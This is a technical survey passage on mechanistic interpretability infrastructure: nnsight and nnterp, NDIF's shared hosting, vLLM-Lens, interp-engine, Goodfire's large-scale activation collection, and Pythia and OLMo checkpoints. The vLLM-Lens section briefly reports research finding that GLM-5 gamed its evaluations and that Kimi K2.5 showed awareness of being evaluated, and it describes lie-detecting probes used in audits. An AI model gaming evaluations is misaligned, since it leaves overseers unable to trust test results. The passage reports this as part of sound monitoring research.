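Here $h$ is the activation at one layer and position, $\ell$ is a logit, and the gradient comes from the corrupted run. The estimate assumes that the logit changes in proportion to the change in the activation, which is only approximately true over the full distance between two activations. Researchers therefore tend to use it to find promising locations and then patch those directly.

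**Values inside a module.** Hooks give access to a module's inputs and outputs, but not to the values computed in between. TransformerLens got around this by writing its own modules. nnsight's `.source` attribute wraps each function call in a module's Python code so that users can read and replace its inputs and outputs. In recent Hugging Face code for GPT-2, `model.transformer.h[5].attn.source.attention_interface_0.output` is the output of the sixth layer's attention function. Printing `.source` shows the code and the available names. These names come from Hugging Face's code, so an experiment can break if Hugging Face renames a function. `.source` also can't access the attention weights inside a fast attention routine.

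### From an intervention graph to running code

In the first version of nnsight, as Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues described it in 2024, code in a trace block built a graph of operations before the model ran, instead of running alongside the model. Reading `.output` returned a stand-in called a proxy, and each operation on a proxy added a node to the graph and returned another proxy. When the block ended, nnsight attached hooks to the modules used in the graph, ran the model, executed each part of the graph when the model reached the corresponding module, and removed the hooks.

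They defined this intervention graph precisely. The model is a graph $C=(V,A,E)$, where $V$ contains values, $A$ contains operations and $E$ the edges between them. The researcher's code is a second graph, $C'=(V',A',E')$, and two sets of edges connect the two:

$$\text{getters } \mathcal{G}\subseteq V\times A', \qquad \text{setters } \mathcal{S}\subseteq V'\times A$$

A getter passed a value from the model to the experiment, and a setter passed one back. The combined graph couldn't contain a loop, so an experiment could copy from layer 5 to layer 10 in the same run but not from 10 to 5. The graph also made memory easy to manage, because nnsight could delete each value once no remaining node used it. `.save()` kept a value by adding a node that never finished using it. nnsight could also store the whole graph as a text file and send it to a server.

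A proxy had no value while the code was building the graph, so Python could not evaluate a condition such as `if hidden.norm() > 100:`. Ordinary loops and printing caused similar problems, so users had to learn nnsight's replacements. For instance, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' example of remote training loops over its data with `session.iter` and prints the weights with `iterator.log`. The library also had to intercept operations one by one to record them, including all 217 of PyTorch's basic tensor operations.

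By the 0.5 releases of 2025, the developers had replaced the graph. nnsight now compiled the block into a function and ran it in a separate thread, which could pause and resume independently of the rest of the program. Because the code receives real tensors, `if`, `for`, `print` and functions from other libraries work normally.

In exchange, the code has to access layers in the order the model runs them. With a graph, nnsight sorted the operations by module before running them, so two unrelated lines could read layer 10 and then layer 2. Threaded code that has waited for layer 10 can't then get layer 2, since the model has already passed it. Finding and compiling the block each time also slowed the code, and release notes from December 2025, collected by NDIF (2026), introduce an option to cache that work for traces inside loops. Another option in the same release turns off variable sharing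 between `invoke` blocks. The notes say that most people don't use this sharing and should probably turn it off, but anyone who patches from one `invoke` to another depends on it.

### nnterp's uniform names

nnsight keeps each model's original module names, which differ between families such as GPT-2 and Llama. Dumas wrote nnterp as a thin layer on top of nnsight to make these uniform. It uses nnsight's own renaming option, with a list of substitutions for each architecture. For GPT-2, `h` becomes `layers`, `attn` becomes `self_attn` and `ln_f` becomes `ln_final`. The original names keep working, and users can add a list for a model that nnterp doesn't recognise.

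Some modules return tensors and others return tuples, and new names alone don't fix this difference. In nnsight 0.8.4, a GPT-2 layer outputs a plain tensor, but an older package page for *nnsight* uses `.output[0]` to read it, which now causes the silent error described in the first section. nnterp's accessors, such as `layers_output[5]`, always return the tensor, whatever the module returns. The patch in the earlier example would be `model.layers_output[7][:, 9] = name`, and the same line would work on Llama if the token were in the same position.

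When nnterp loads a model, it quickly checks that outputs have the expected shapes, that changing an activation changes the model's output, and that skipping layers doesn't let information flow backwards. If the user has requested attention probabilities, it also checks that they add up to 1. Dumas lists 26 model classes that work, although attention probabilities are unfinished for four of them. nnterp gets these probabilities through `.source`, so they also depend on Hugging Face's variable names.

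Dumas describes the checks as sanity checks, not a guarantee of correctness. They can't detect when the same name refers to different quantities in two models. In GPT-2, the output of `mlp` is added directly to the residual stream. Gemma 2, a family of open-weight models from Google, normalises that output again before adding it. `mlps_output` therefore has the right shape in both models, but it is what the MLP adds to the stream only in GPT-2. A researcher comparing the two would have to read the model code to find this difference.

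nnterp also includes a tool that tracks the probability of an answer and handles the leading-space problem from the first section. If the target is "London", the tool counts the first token both with and without a space before the word.

### Speed, convenience and debugging

Speed gives little reason to choose one wrapper over another. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed four libraries on a computer with four H100 GPUs, patching activations for a batch of 32 prompts. The times are in seconds:

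| Library | Loading Llama 3.1 8B | Patching GPT-2 XL | Patching Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| baukit | 4.5 | 0.073 | 0.352 |
| pyvene | 5.7 | 0.074 | 0.348 |
| nnsight | 6.0 | 0.073 | 0.335 |
| TransformerLens | 20.6 | 0.205 | 0.332 |

The authors attribute TransformerLens's slow loading to its conversion of the weights. They call the patching times comparable, which is true for Llama but not for GPT-2 XL, where TransformerLens took nearly three times as long. The comparison dates from 2024, when TransformerLens still rewrote every model and nnsight still built graphs, so it is weak evidence of how the current versions of those two perform. How a researcher writes the experiment can affect speed more than the choice of library. NDIF's *NNsight Best Practices* recommends stopping a trace once it has collected the needed activations, which often makes the trace two to five times faster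 on large models.

baukit is probably the least work for reading or changing a few activations in a small model. A hook function is ordinary Python, and a debugger can stop inside it. pyvene is better suited to experiments that train an intervention or that other people need to load and rerun, if the experiment fits its configuration format. nnsight restricts the code less, and the same trace can run on a server or through vLLM. None of the three prepares weights for analysis as TransformerLens does, so a researcher who wants to split a logit into contributions from each head has to handle the normalisation scales and biases separately.

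Debugging is the hardest part of nnsight's design. In the graph version, a line with a wrong index could raise no error when Python recorded it, then fail after the block ended and the model was running. The developers first addressed this with scanning, which runs the model on fake tensors that have shapes and data types but no numbers. A second feature, validation, tries each intervention on the fake tensors as the user writes it. Together they catch mismatched shapes before a full run of the model, but they miss a patch at the wrong token because a vector from the wrong token still has the right shape.

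The move to real tensors helped more, since a user can now print a value at the line where the code uses it. Scanning is still available for checking shapes before a run. The move also made new errors possible, such as reading layers out of order. Another occurs when a trace loops over generated tokens without a set number of steps, in which case the code after the loop never runs. Writing `tracer.iter[:5]` avoids this by ending the loop after five steps. The January 2026 release added warnings about both errors to the documentation, with a troubleshooting table for the first. It also added tests for debugging and error handling, and a guide of about 1,800 lines for AI coding agents. The page for 0.8.4 has instructions for installing nnsight's documentation in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

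## NDIF, vLLM-Lens and interp-engine for very large open models

baukit, pyvene and nnsight can wrap almost any PyTorch model, but some computer still has to hold the model in memory. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, enough to fill sixteen 48-gigabyte GPUs and most of a seventeenth before the model has processed a single token. Few university groups have that much hardware, and they have fallen further behind. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared the median size of publicly released models with the median size of the models in interpretability papers. The ratio was 2.7 in 2019–2020 and 10.3 in 2024.

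Speed is also a problem. HF Transformers normally generates text for a fixed batch of prompts, so if 31 of 32 answers are complete, the GPU keeps running for the last one. An inference server such as vLLM starts a new request whenever one finishes, which makes it much faster on large jobs. But it also puts tokens from unrelated requests in the same tensor, and an ordinary hook receives that tensor with no indication of which rows belong to which prompt.

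Researchers can avoid these problems by sending their experiments to a shared service that has already loaded the model. If they have enough GPUs, they can instead run a fast inference server modified to give access to the model's activations.

### One request through NDIF

NDIF, the service run by nnsight's developers, is the main example of the shared approach. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe how NDIF handles requests, such as one to test whether zeroing one MLP in Llama 3.1 405B changes the model's answer to a prompt.

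When the researcher loads the model, nnsight downloads its configuration from Hugging Face but not its weights. It uses the configuration to build a "meta" model, which has all the modules and the shapes of their parameters but not their values. The meta model takes almost no memory, and it lets the researcher refer to `model.model.layers[60].mlp` in a trace as if the real model were loaded.

Adding `remote=True` to the trace makes nnsight send the experiment to NDIF's web server, which queues it for the GPUs holding the model. NDIF uses tensor parallelism for its largest models, so each GPU holds a slice of each large weight matrix and computes part of each layer's output. The process handling the first slice passes the request to the others, and they run the prompt together.

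When an experiment uses a value that is split between GPUs, such as the MLP's output, NDIF gathers the pieces into one tensor, applies the researcher's operation, and splits the result again. Researchers can therefore treat the output as a single tensor, as they would with GPT-2 on a laptop.

After the run, NDIF stores the values the researcher marked with `.save()` and notifies the researcher's computer. nnsight then downloads them and assigns them to the variables in the trace. Large downloads are slow, and saving activations from a large model can quickly produce one. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a residual stream of 16,384 numbers per token, so saving the stream after every layer for one 1,000-token text means downloading about four gigabytes. If the researcher only needs the difference between two logits, the code can compute it on the server and save one number. nnsight can also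 send several runs as one `session`, which keeps an activation from a clean run on the server for use in the patched run.

### How users share one copy of a model

Anthropic's Garcon gave each user a separate copy of the model because users could run any code on the server, which made sharing a copy unsafe. Separate copies are expensive to host when each takes up 810 gigabytes.

NDIF's users share a copy of the model. An intervention changes the activations in one run but doesn't alter the model for the next user. Users can't access the shared weights directly, and those who want to work with the parameters get a copy of them. NDIF also relies on Hugging Face for permissions. Some developers require approval to download their models, and users without it can't get the files needed to build the meta model and send a request.

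In the version that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe, NDIF runs one request at a time on each copy of a model. They planned to batch prompts from different users but had not yet done so. To estimate how long users would wait, they simulated between 1 and 100 users sending short prompts to Llama 3.1 8B on a single GPU. The median response time rose roughly in proportion to the number of users, and response times became less predictable.

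Their argument that sharing is safe relies partly on the intervention graph, because a request could only contain operations that nnsight had recorded in it. Now nnsight uses ordinary Python code instead, which is closer to the arrangement they considered unsafe in Garcon, so NDIF has to restrict the code by other means.

### NDIF against a private node and Petals

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues ran the 32-prompt patching test from the previous section both on a private computer with four H100 GPUs and through NDIF. OPT is a family of open-weight models that Meta released in 2022. Times are in seconds:

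| Model | Private node: loading | Private node: patching | NDIF: setup | NDIF: patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| OPT-6.7B | 3.47 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| OPT-66B | 23.70 | 1.89 | 0.42 | 2.74 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.62 | 1.99 | 0.70 | 2.37 |

NDIF patches more slowly than the private node in every row, because the request and the result have to travel over a network. It saves time only because the model is already loaded. A single batch on OPT-66B takes 3.2 seconds in total through NDIF and 25.6 on the private node. However, a researcher who runs many batches on the private node only has to load the model once. Each batch on OPT-66B is 0.85 seconds faster there, so the private node overtakes NDIF at the 28th batch. For Llama 3.1 70B, where the difference in patching time is smaller, this happens at the 114th.

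NDIF mainly helps people who don't have four H100s, or who would have to wait hours for a turn on a university cluster. If a suitable node is free, speed is not a good reason to use NDIF for a long experiment. The table excludes time spent waiting for a cluster or in NDIF's queue.

Petals is an earlier system for running large models on shared hardware. Volunteers each host some of a model's layers, and a user's request passes from one volunteer's computer to the next. Petals doesn't run the user's interventions on those computers, so to change an activation, the user has to receive it, edit it locally and send it back.

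Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues set up private copies of both systems, each on one GPU, with a network connection of about 60 megabytes per second. The two took about the same time for ordinary inference, but NDIF was much faster for patching because it transfers much less data. By a rough calculation, the residual stream at one layer of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model takes up about 10 megabytes for 32 prompts of 20 tokens each, and would take about 0.17 seconds to send in each direction on that connection. The 32 logit differences that NDIF returns take up 128 bytes. The test used a single server for each system, so it doesn't measure how either one performs across many computers in different places.

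### Access to NDIF, and a European pilot

NDIF is free to use and runs on part of Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the hardware is for research and educational users with an affiliation or a collaborator in the United States. Anyone can install nnsight and NDIF's server software on their own machines. People can also run some experiments without writing code through Workbench, NDIF's browser application.

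NDIF's *Get Started* mentions that it hosts several sizes of Llama 3.1 and some DeepSeek-R1 models. NDIF's home page also features OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, the older GPT-J-6B and an image generator, FLUX.1-Schnell. Users can have other open models loaded on demand, including training checkpoints, but they then have to wait for the model to load, which NDIF otherwise avoids. The largest model on the home page, Llama 3.1 405B, dates from July 2024, and developers have since released much stronger open models.

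European researchers without an American collaborator can't use Delta, which was one reason for a pilot called the European Deep Inference Fabric. Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues (*eDIF*, 2025) installed NDIF's software on a server with eight 48-gigabyte GPUs at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany. They accepted 16 researchers from seven countries, out of 29 applicants, and ran the pilot for about six weeks in May and June 2025.

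Three models took up all eight of the server's GPUs. A 70-billion-parameter Llama that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on outputs of its R1 model needed five, an 8-billion-parameter version needed two, and GPT-2 Small took the last one. GPT-2 Small's weights fill only about half a gigabyte, but the software couldn't share a GPU between models, so most of that GPU's memory went unused.

The server handled more than 700 requests on its busiest day, and most of them succeeded. Models sometimes froze, and some that ran across several GPUs crashed. Downloading activations took up to 30 minutes. Heithoff and colleagues acknowledge that few participants gave feedback. About half of those who did estimated that eDIF had saved them 10–30% of their time, and a third estimated 30–50%.

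They also tried eDIF on a university supercomputer with AMD GPUs. Most of the model code worked after small changes. The supercomputer's rules were a bigger obstacle, because jobs there have a time limit and a service like NDIF has to keep its models loaded indefinitely. The cluster also didn't allow Docker, which NDIF uses for packaging, so the researchers had to rebuild much of the setup. A university with a supercomputer may therefore still need separate machines to offer this kind of service. The Ansbach server stayed open to selected users after the pilot.

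### How vLLM-Lens keeps requests apart

vLLM-Lens is a plug-in for vLLM that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, publishes as open-source software. Its developers wanted to study newer and larger models than other tools could handle. They point to work by Read and colleagues (2026), who found that GLM-5, a model with about 750 billion parameters, gamed its evaluations, and that the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 showed awareness of being evaluated. Smaller models didn't show the same behaviour, so researchers could not have used them as substitutes.

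The plug-in has to work out which rows of vLLM's mixed batch belong to which request. Suppose vLLM is handling three requests at the same moment. Request A has a new prompt of five tokens. Request B is partway through its answer, so it contributes only its latest token. Request C has a new prompt of four tokens. vLLM joins these into one tensor with ten rows and no gaps:

| Rows | Request | What it asked for |
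|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | A | ordinary text |
| 5 | B | steering at layer 20 |
| 6–9 | C | a copy of the residual stream at layer 20 |

vLLM keeps a list of where each request starts, which here is `[0, 5, 6, 10]`, and a matching list of request names. The final 10 marks the end of the batch. A hook from vLLM-Lens reads both lists at layer 20. It adds B's steering vector to row 5, copies rows 6 to 9 for C, and leaves A's rows alone. At the next step, all three requests are generating one token each, so the boundaries become `[0, 1, 2, 3]` and the hook looks them up again. An error here would be hard to notice. If the hook used the old boundaries, for instance, it could steer somebody else's answer without causing a crash.

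Researchers specify these operations through extra settings in an ordinary vLLM request. A steering request includes the vector, its strength, and the layers and token positions where vLLM-Lens should add it. PyPI's *vLLM plugin for interacting with activations during inference* has an example that records activations in one run and inserts them into a second, which uses an "activation oracle", a model trained to answer questions about activations.

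Tensor parallelism is simpler to handle in vLLM-Lens than in NDIF because vLLM-Lens only works with the residual stream. The GPUs add up their partial results before the next layer reads the stream, leaving each GPU with an identical copy. vLLM-Lens can therefore record the stream from one GPU, but it has to apply steering on all of them to keep the copies identical. Values inside an attention layer may be split between GPUs, and capturing those would require gathering them, as NDIF does.

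*Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a separate system that builds the logit lens and steering into tensor-parallel inference for Llama and Qwen models with up to 70 billion parameters. The paper overstates the limits of earlier methods by presenting them as failing to scale beyond about 10 billion parameters, since NDIF was already running patching experiments on Llama 3.1 70B in 2024.

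vLLM-Lens also works with Inspect, the institute's open-source framework for testing models. Researchers used to generate a model's answers in vLLM and then process the same text again in HF Transformers to get the activations. With vLLM-Lens, they can apply a lie-detecting probe while the model is answering, and in the same batch question it in the ordinary way.

### The vLLM-Lens benchmark

The vLLM-Lens developers timed several tools as they generated 1,000 completions to prompts from Alpaca, a public set of instructions. The tools ran OPT-30B on one GPU and recorded the residual stream at one layer for every token. vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times faster than HF Transformers with hooks, 10.6 times faster than the vLLM version of nnsight 0.6.3, and 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens. It was about 20% slower than vLLM with no recording.

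These differences are much bigger than those in the previous section's table, where four libraries each took about a third of a second to patch Llama 3.1 8B. That test ran a fixed batch through the model, whereas this one generated text, which is where vLLM's scheduling helps most. A researcher patching single tokens in fixed prompts shouldn't expect an eightfold gain from switching to vLLM-Lens.

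Most of the advantage over HF Transformers comes from vLLM itself. IBM's vLLM Hook, an independent plug-in, gives a similar result on a small model. According to its slides, steering Microsoft's Phi-3-mini took 25.1 seconds in HF Transformers and about 2.7 seconds with vLLM Hook, nearly the same as running vLLM without steering.

The comparison with nnsight is out of date. nnsight 0.6.3 was slower than plain HF Transformers even though it ran on vLLM. The vLLM-Lens developers attribute most of the slowness to problems that nnsight's team was already fixing. In a provisional test of the revised code, nnsight matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU and was 1.9 times slower on four.

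The benchmark also comes from vLLM-Lens's own developers, who ran it on the cluster they had used to optimise the tool and say this may have biased the results. They tried to be fair to the alternatives by starting HF Transformers and TransformerLens at a batch size of 512 and halving it until the job fitted in memory. But they think the test may understate the benefit for real audits, where different prompts in a batch need different treatment.

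Their second test involved several computers, each with four H100s. They ran three lie-detecting probes on 371 examples of role-playing:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | GPUs | Minutes and seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 | 2 | 1:58 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 120 | 4 | 1:56 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 | 16 | 3:22 |
| GLM 5 | 745 | 20 | 5:43 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,000 | 16 | 4:26 |

vLLM-Lens ran the three largest models by combining tensor parallelism with pipeline parallelism, which puts successive groups of layers on different computers. nnsight's vLLM version didn't support pipeline parallelism at the time. The table shows that an experiment on a trillion-parameter model can finish in under five minutes, but it doesn't show how much faster vLLM-Lens is than the alternatives, because the developers couldn't complete the multi-computer test in nnsight without running out of memory. Running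 Kimi K2.5 this way requires access to sixteen H100s.

vLLM-Lens offers far fewer operations than nnsight or TransformerLens. Patching a single attention head, for example, isn't possible without adding new hooks. The developers kept the code small so that users could extend it, and report that AI coding agents can add hooks fairly easily.

### interp-engine and its 34 hook points

interp-engine, released on 31 August 2026, gives access to more of the model at similar speeds. Johnny Lin and others built it to run the analyses on Neuronpedia. Lin (2026), in *Introducing: interp-engine*, describes 34 hook points with the same names in every supported architecture, from GPT-2 to Gemma 4. They include points in the attention layers and points for newer designs that keep several residual streams side by side. Unlike TransformerLens, interp-engine runs on vLLM by default.

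Lin reports that interp-engine has more than 40 times the throughput of HF Transformers on DeepSeek V4 Flash. In a demonstration with the same model, it ran Jacobian Lens, one of Neuronpedia's analyses, about seven times faster and gave the same output. The two figures probably differ because throughput counts all the requests that a server handles together, which is where vLLM has the biggest advantage. The sevenfold figure is a better guide for a researcher waiting on one result, and the 40-fold figure is more relevant to a website with many visitors. Lin's headline figures compare interp-engine only with HF Transformers, so they don't show whether it is faster than vLLM-Lens or the current nnsight. Lin also reports checking interp-engine's outputs against other engines on more than 50 models.

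interp-engine also includes a calculator for choosing hardware. An inference server needs memory for saved keys and values as well as for the model's weights, and a user who underestimates this will find that the server crashes or can only handle short prompts. In Lin's example, the user selects Qwen 3.6-27B, the hook points needed and the engine's fastest mode, which takes more memory. The calculator finds the smallest single GPU that will work, estimates how many requests it can handle at once, and provides the code to load the model.

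### Three billion tokens through Kimi K2 Thinking

Training a sparse autoencoder takes far more activations than a patching experiment or a probe. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the interpretability company collected training activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. Goodfire wanted the residual stream at one layer for 3 billion tokens. Even compressed, this came to about 33 terabytes, or 11 kilobytes per token, and each additional layer would have added about as much.

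At 100 tokens per second, the job would have taken 347 days. Goodfire modified SGLang, another open-source inference server, and reached 14,000 tokens per second on a computer with eight GPUs. Ten of these computers could finish the job in six hours. Goodfire estimates that a simpler approach on the same hardware would have taken nearly a week.

Much of the speed came from avoiding text generation. Goodfire prepared all the text in advance, so the model only had to process it. A model can process many prompt tokens at once, but it generates tokens one at a time because each depends on those before it. Goodfire could also leave out support for CUDA graphs, prerecorded sequences of GPU operations that mainly speed up generation and make hooks harder to add. As in vLLM-Lens, Goodfire recorded the residual stream after the GPUs had combined their results, so it didn't have to gather data from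 each GPU.

The remaining difficulty was getting the data out. Over six hours, 33 terabytes works out at about 150 megabytes per second for each computer, and the model would lose time if it had to stop for every transfer. Goodfire split the work into stages that run at the same time:

1. The server copies each activation tensor to a reserved area of the GPU's own memory, which is quick, and the model moves on to the next layer.
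2. A separate thread waits for that copy to finish and moves it to the computer's main memory.
3. Another thread separates the mixed batch into individual documents, labels each activation with its source, compresses the result and writes it to disk.

Labelling is harder than in the three-request example because SGLang also cuts long documents into chunks. If it processes a 10,000-token document in chunks of 4,096, row 100 of the third chunk is token 8,292 of the document, counting from zero. The writing thread has to add these offsets correctly for every document. Researchers usually work out what a latent represents by looking at the text where it is most active, so wrong labels would point them to the wrong words, even though the autoencoder could still learn from the activations, since it only has to reconstruct them.

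Goodfire trained an autoencoder on this collection and added steering to the same modified server. In its demonstrations, users turn latents up or down while the model is reasoning, and the rest of the reasoning changes. These are selected examples, and Goodfire reports no measurement of how often steering works or whether it makes the model's answers worse. The speed and storage figures also come from Goodfire.

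## Pythia and OLMo as models released with their training history

Developers of most open models release only the finished weights. With those, a researcher can find the attention heads in GPT-2 Small that help to supply "Mary" in the sentence about Mary and John. But the researcher can't tell from the weights when those heads developed that function, which texts led to it, or whether similar heads would appear if OpenAI trained GPT-2 again with another random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and the shuffling of the data. Answering these questions requires checkpoints saved during training, the training data, and repeated runs. EleutherAI released much of this with its Pythia family of models, as did the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, with its OLMo family.

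### The design of Pythia

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained the Pythia models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the Pile, a public collection of English text. Each was trained on the same text in the same order, with about 2.1 million tokens per step for 143,000 steps, or 300 billion tokens in total. Biderman and colleagues saved 154 checkpoints of each model: one before training, ten at steps doubling from 1 to 512, and one every 1,000 steps. Adding `revision="step1000"` to the usual Hugging Face loading call loads the checkpoint from step 1,000, and NDIF can load checkpoints on request.

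Because the batch size is the same throughout, the smallest and largest models have seen the same text by step 1,000, so the data can't explain any difference in their behavior at that step. But the models differ in more than parameter count. Larger models have lower learning rates, and the 410-million-parameter model has 24 layers while the 1-billion-parameter model has only 16.

Pythia's layers also differ from GPT-2's in that the attention heads and the MLP read the same input and add their outputs together, so the MLP can't use the output of the heads in its own layer. Researchers looking for a GPT-2 circuit in Pythia need to account for this difference.

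The known data order lets researchers test whether a text's position in training affects how likely the model is to memorise it. Biderman and colleagues gave the 12-billion-parameter model the first 32 tokens of each training sequence and checked whether it produced the next 32 exactly. Several of them had expected the model to memorise late text more often, but the memorised sequences were spread evenly through training.

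Researchers can also resume training from a checkpoint with altered data. Biderman and colleagues reran the last 7% of training for four Pythia model sizes with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. All four then scored lower on WinoBias, a test of gender stereotypes about occupations, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model went from favouring the stereotyped answer to favouring the opposite. Since the rest of the text was unchanged, the pronouns must account for the difference.

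A second set of eight Pythia models was trained on a copy of the Pile with near-duplicate documents removed. That copy has 207 billion tokens, so training begins a second pass through it at around step 99,000. Researchers can study the effect of repeating the data by comparing checkpoints from just before and just after that point. Biderman and colleagues compared the two sets of models and found no clear performance benefit from removing near-duplicates.

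### Attention heads that change jobs

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, used Pythia's checkpoints to study how circuits form during training. A circuit is a small set of components and connections that can do a task nearly as well as the whole model, even when everything outside it receives activations from a corrupted prompt. One of their four tasks was completing the sentence about Mary and John. For each checkpoint of the models up to 2.8 billion parameters, they scored every connection with a variant of attribution patching, then searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

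Most of the models formed induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens, at around step 1,000. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it, so after "A B … A" it predicts B. Name-mover heads, which copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence, appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, just before or while the models learned the task. Model size made little difference to these timings.

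In Pythia-160M, individual heads kept changing after that. Head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion, a tenth of the way through training. Other heads took over, and the model's performance held steady. A researcher with only the final weights could not tell that this head had ever been a name mover.

Tigges and colleagues then checked whether the algorithm changed along with the heads. They reverse-engineered the final Mary-and-John circuit into three steps and measured how much of the model's performance depended on each step at earlier checkpoints. The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the answer, with no sudden shifts when heads swapped roles. So a circuit found at the end of training may describe the algorithm well at other points in training but list the wrong heads. They tracked the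 algorithm only for this task, which small models can learn, and warn that harder tasks may allow more varied solutions.

### Fifty training runs

Tigges and colleagues had one run of each size, so they couldn't tell how much of this depended on the seed. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. These runs provide about 7,000 new checkpoints and, with the original runs, bring the total to ten seeds per size. Each new run changes both the starting weights and the makeup of the batches, so a difference between two of these runs could come from either.

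Runs of the same size usually ended with similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests, but they often disagreed on individual questions. Agreement between seeds settled at about 0.5 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters had spikes in their training loss and ended with unusual accuracy. With only one run per size, researchers could not have known whether they were studying an outlier.

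There is less evidence about whether mechanisms recur across seeds. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that in every seed of Pythia-14M, heads that attend to the previous token emerged at roughly similar checkpoints. That's encouraging, but attending to the previous token is one of the simplest things a head can do, and Pythia-14M is the smallest model in the suite. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) illustrates why recurrence matters with the example of a model trained on data about a disease. A circuit found in that model shouldn't count as an account of the disease unless it also appears in models with other random initializations.

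### Which texts produce induction heads

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, traced induction heads back to the training data. They used an influence function, which estimates how some result would change if the model had trained slightly more on a given sample $z$:

$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -\nabla_\theta L(z)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta f$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the parameters of one attention head, $L(z)$ is the model's loss on the sample $z$, and $f$ measures how strongly the head behaves as an induction head. Training on $z$ moves $\theta$ in the direction $-\nabla_\theta L(z)$, and the score is positive if this step also increases $f$. $H$ describes the curvature of the loss. Chen and colleagues approximated it because computing it exactly takes too much computation.

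A high score is only a prediction, so they tested it by retraining Pythia models of 14 million to 160 million parameters through the period in which the heads form. They kept Pythia's original settings and data order but removed or duplicated the highest-scoring samples, at most 10% of the total. Removing these samples delayed the heads' formation and duplicating them sped it up, while doing the same to random samples had little effect. Many of the top samples were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX and database rows, and one was a meaningless string of repeated characters.

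The heads still strengthened when Chen and colleagues masked 95% of the samples, and the altered models eventually reached similar scores, so no particular text was essential. The repetitive text mainly affected how soon the heads formed.

To link this to behaviour, Chen and colleagues measured in-context learning as the loss at the 500th token minus the average loss over the first 50. A more negative result means the model benefits more from earlier text. In-context learning improved when induction heads formed sooner and worsened when they formed later, which Chen and colleagues call direct causal evidence that the heads support it. This claim seems too strong, because extra repetitive text could also teach other components to use the context, and then induction heads and in-context learning would increase together even if neither caused the other. Chen and colleagues accept that confounders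 are possible. They also cite a more direct test from 2025, in which Crosbie and Shutova disabled the heads in trained models and found that in-context learning got worse.

They also computed influence scores for OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, but the predictions are untested at those sizes because retraining the models was too expensive.

### Olmo 3 and its "model flow"

Ai2 has written the name as Olmo since the third generation. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, and uses the term "model flow" for everything released with them. Base training has three stages: up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general pretraining, 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and 50 or 100 billion tokens that teach the model to handle long documents. For each stage, Ai2 publishes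 the training tokens, the larger pool it selected them from, the code and the intermediate checkpoints.

OLMo's release also covers post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant. Ai2 publishes the example answers, pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and reinforcement-learning problems it used, along with the models that each step produced. Pythia has no equivalent, so researchers can't use it to study how a model learns to refuse requests or to reason at length before answering.

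Pythia is still better for studying the start of training. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses 42 checkpoints from the three base stages of Olmo 3. The first one after the untrained model is from step 1,000. Each step covers about four million tokens, so the model had already trained on about 4 billion. Most Pythia models had induction heads well before that many tokens.

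Repeated runs are also too expensive at this size. Ettinger and colleagues put the computing cost of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model at $2.75 million, for about 56 days on 1,024 H100 GPUs, so training it with ten different seeds would cost more than $27 million.

### Tracing an answer to the training text

Ai2's OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton et al., 2025) searches the training data for exact copies of phrases in a model's output. It uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow. Finding a phrase is then like looking up a word in a dictionary, and it stays fast with trillions of tokens. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), OLMoTrace starts at each word of the output, finds the longest match in the training text, trims it to whole words, and discards matches that lie inside longer ones. In an answer about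 Celine Dion, one match is "Her career took off when she won the 1988".

A match shows that the phrase was in the training data, but not that the model learned it from the matching document or would have answered differently without that document. OLMoTrace also misses close copies. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. The tool did well on snippets of seven tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it ranked the true source much lower than a competing method did, because every renamed variable breaks the match.

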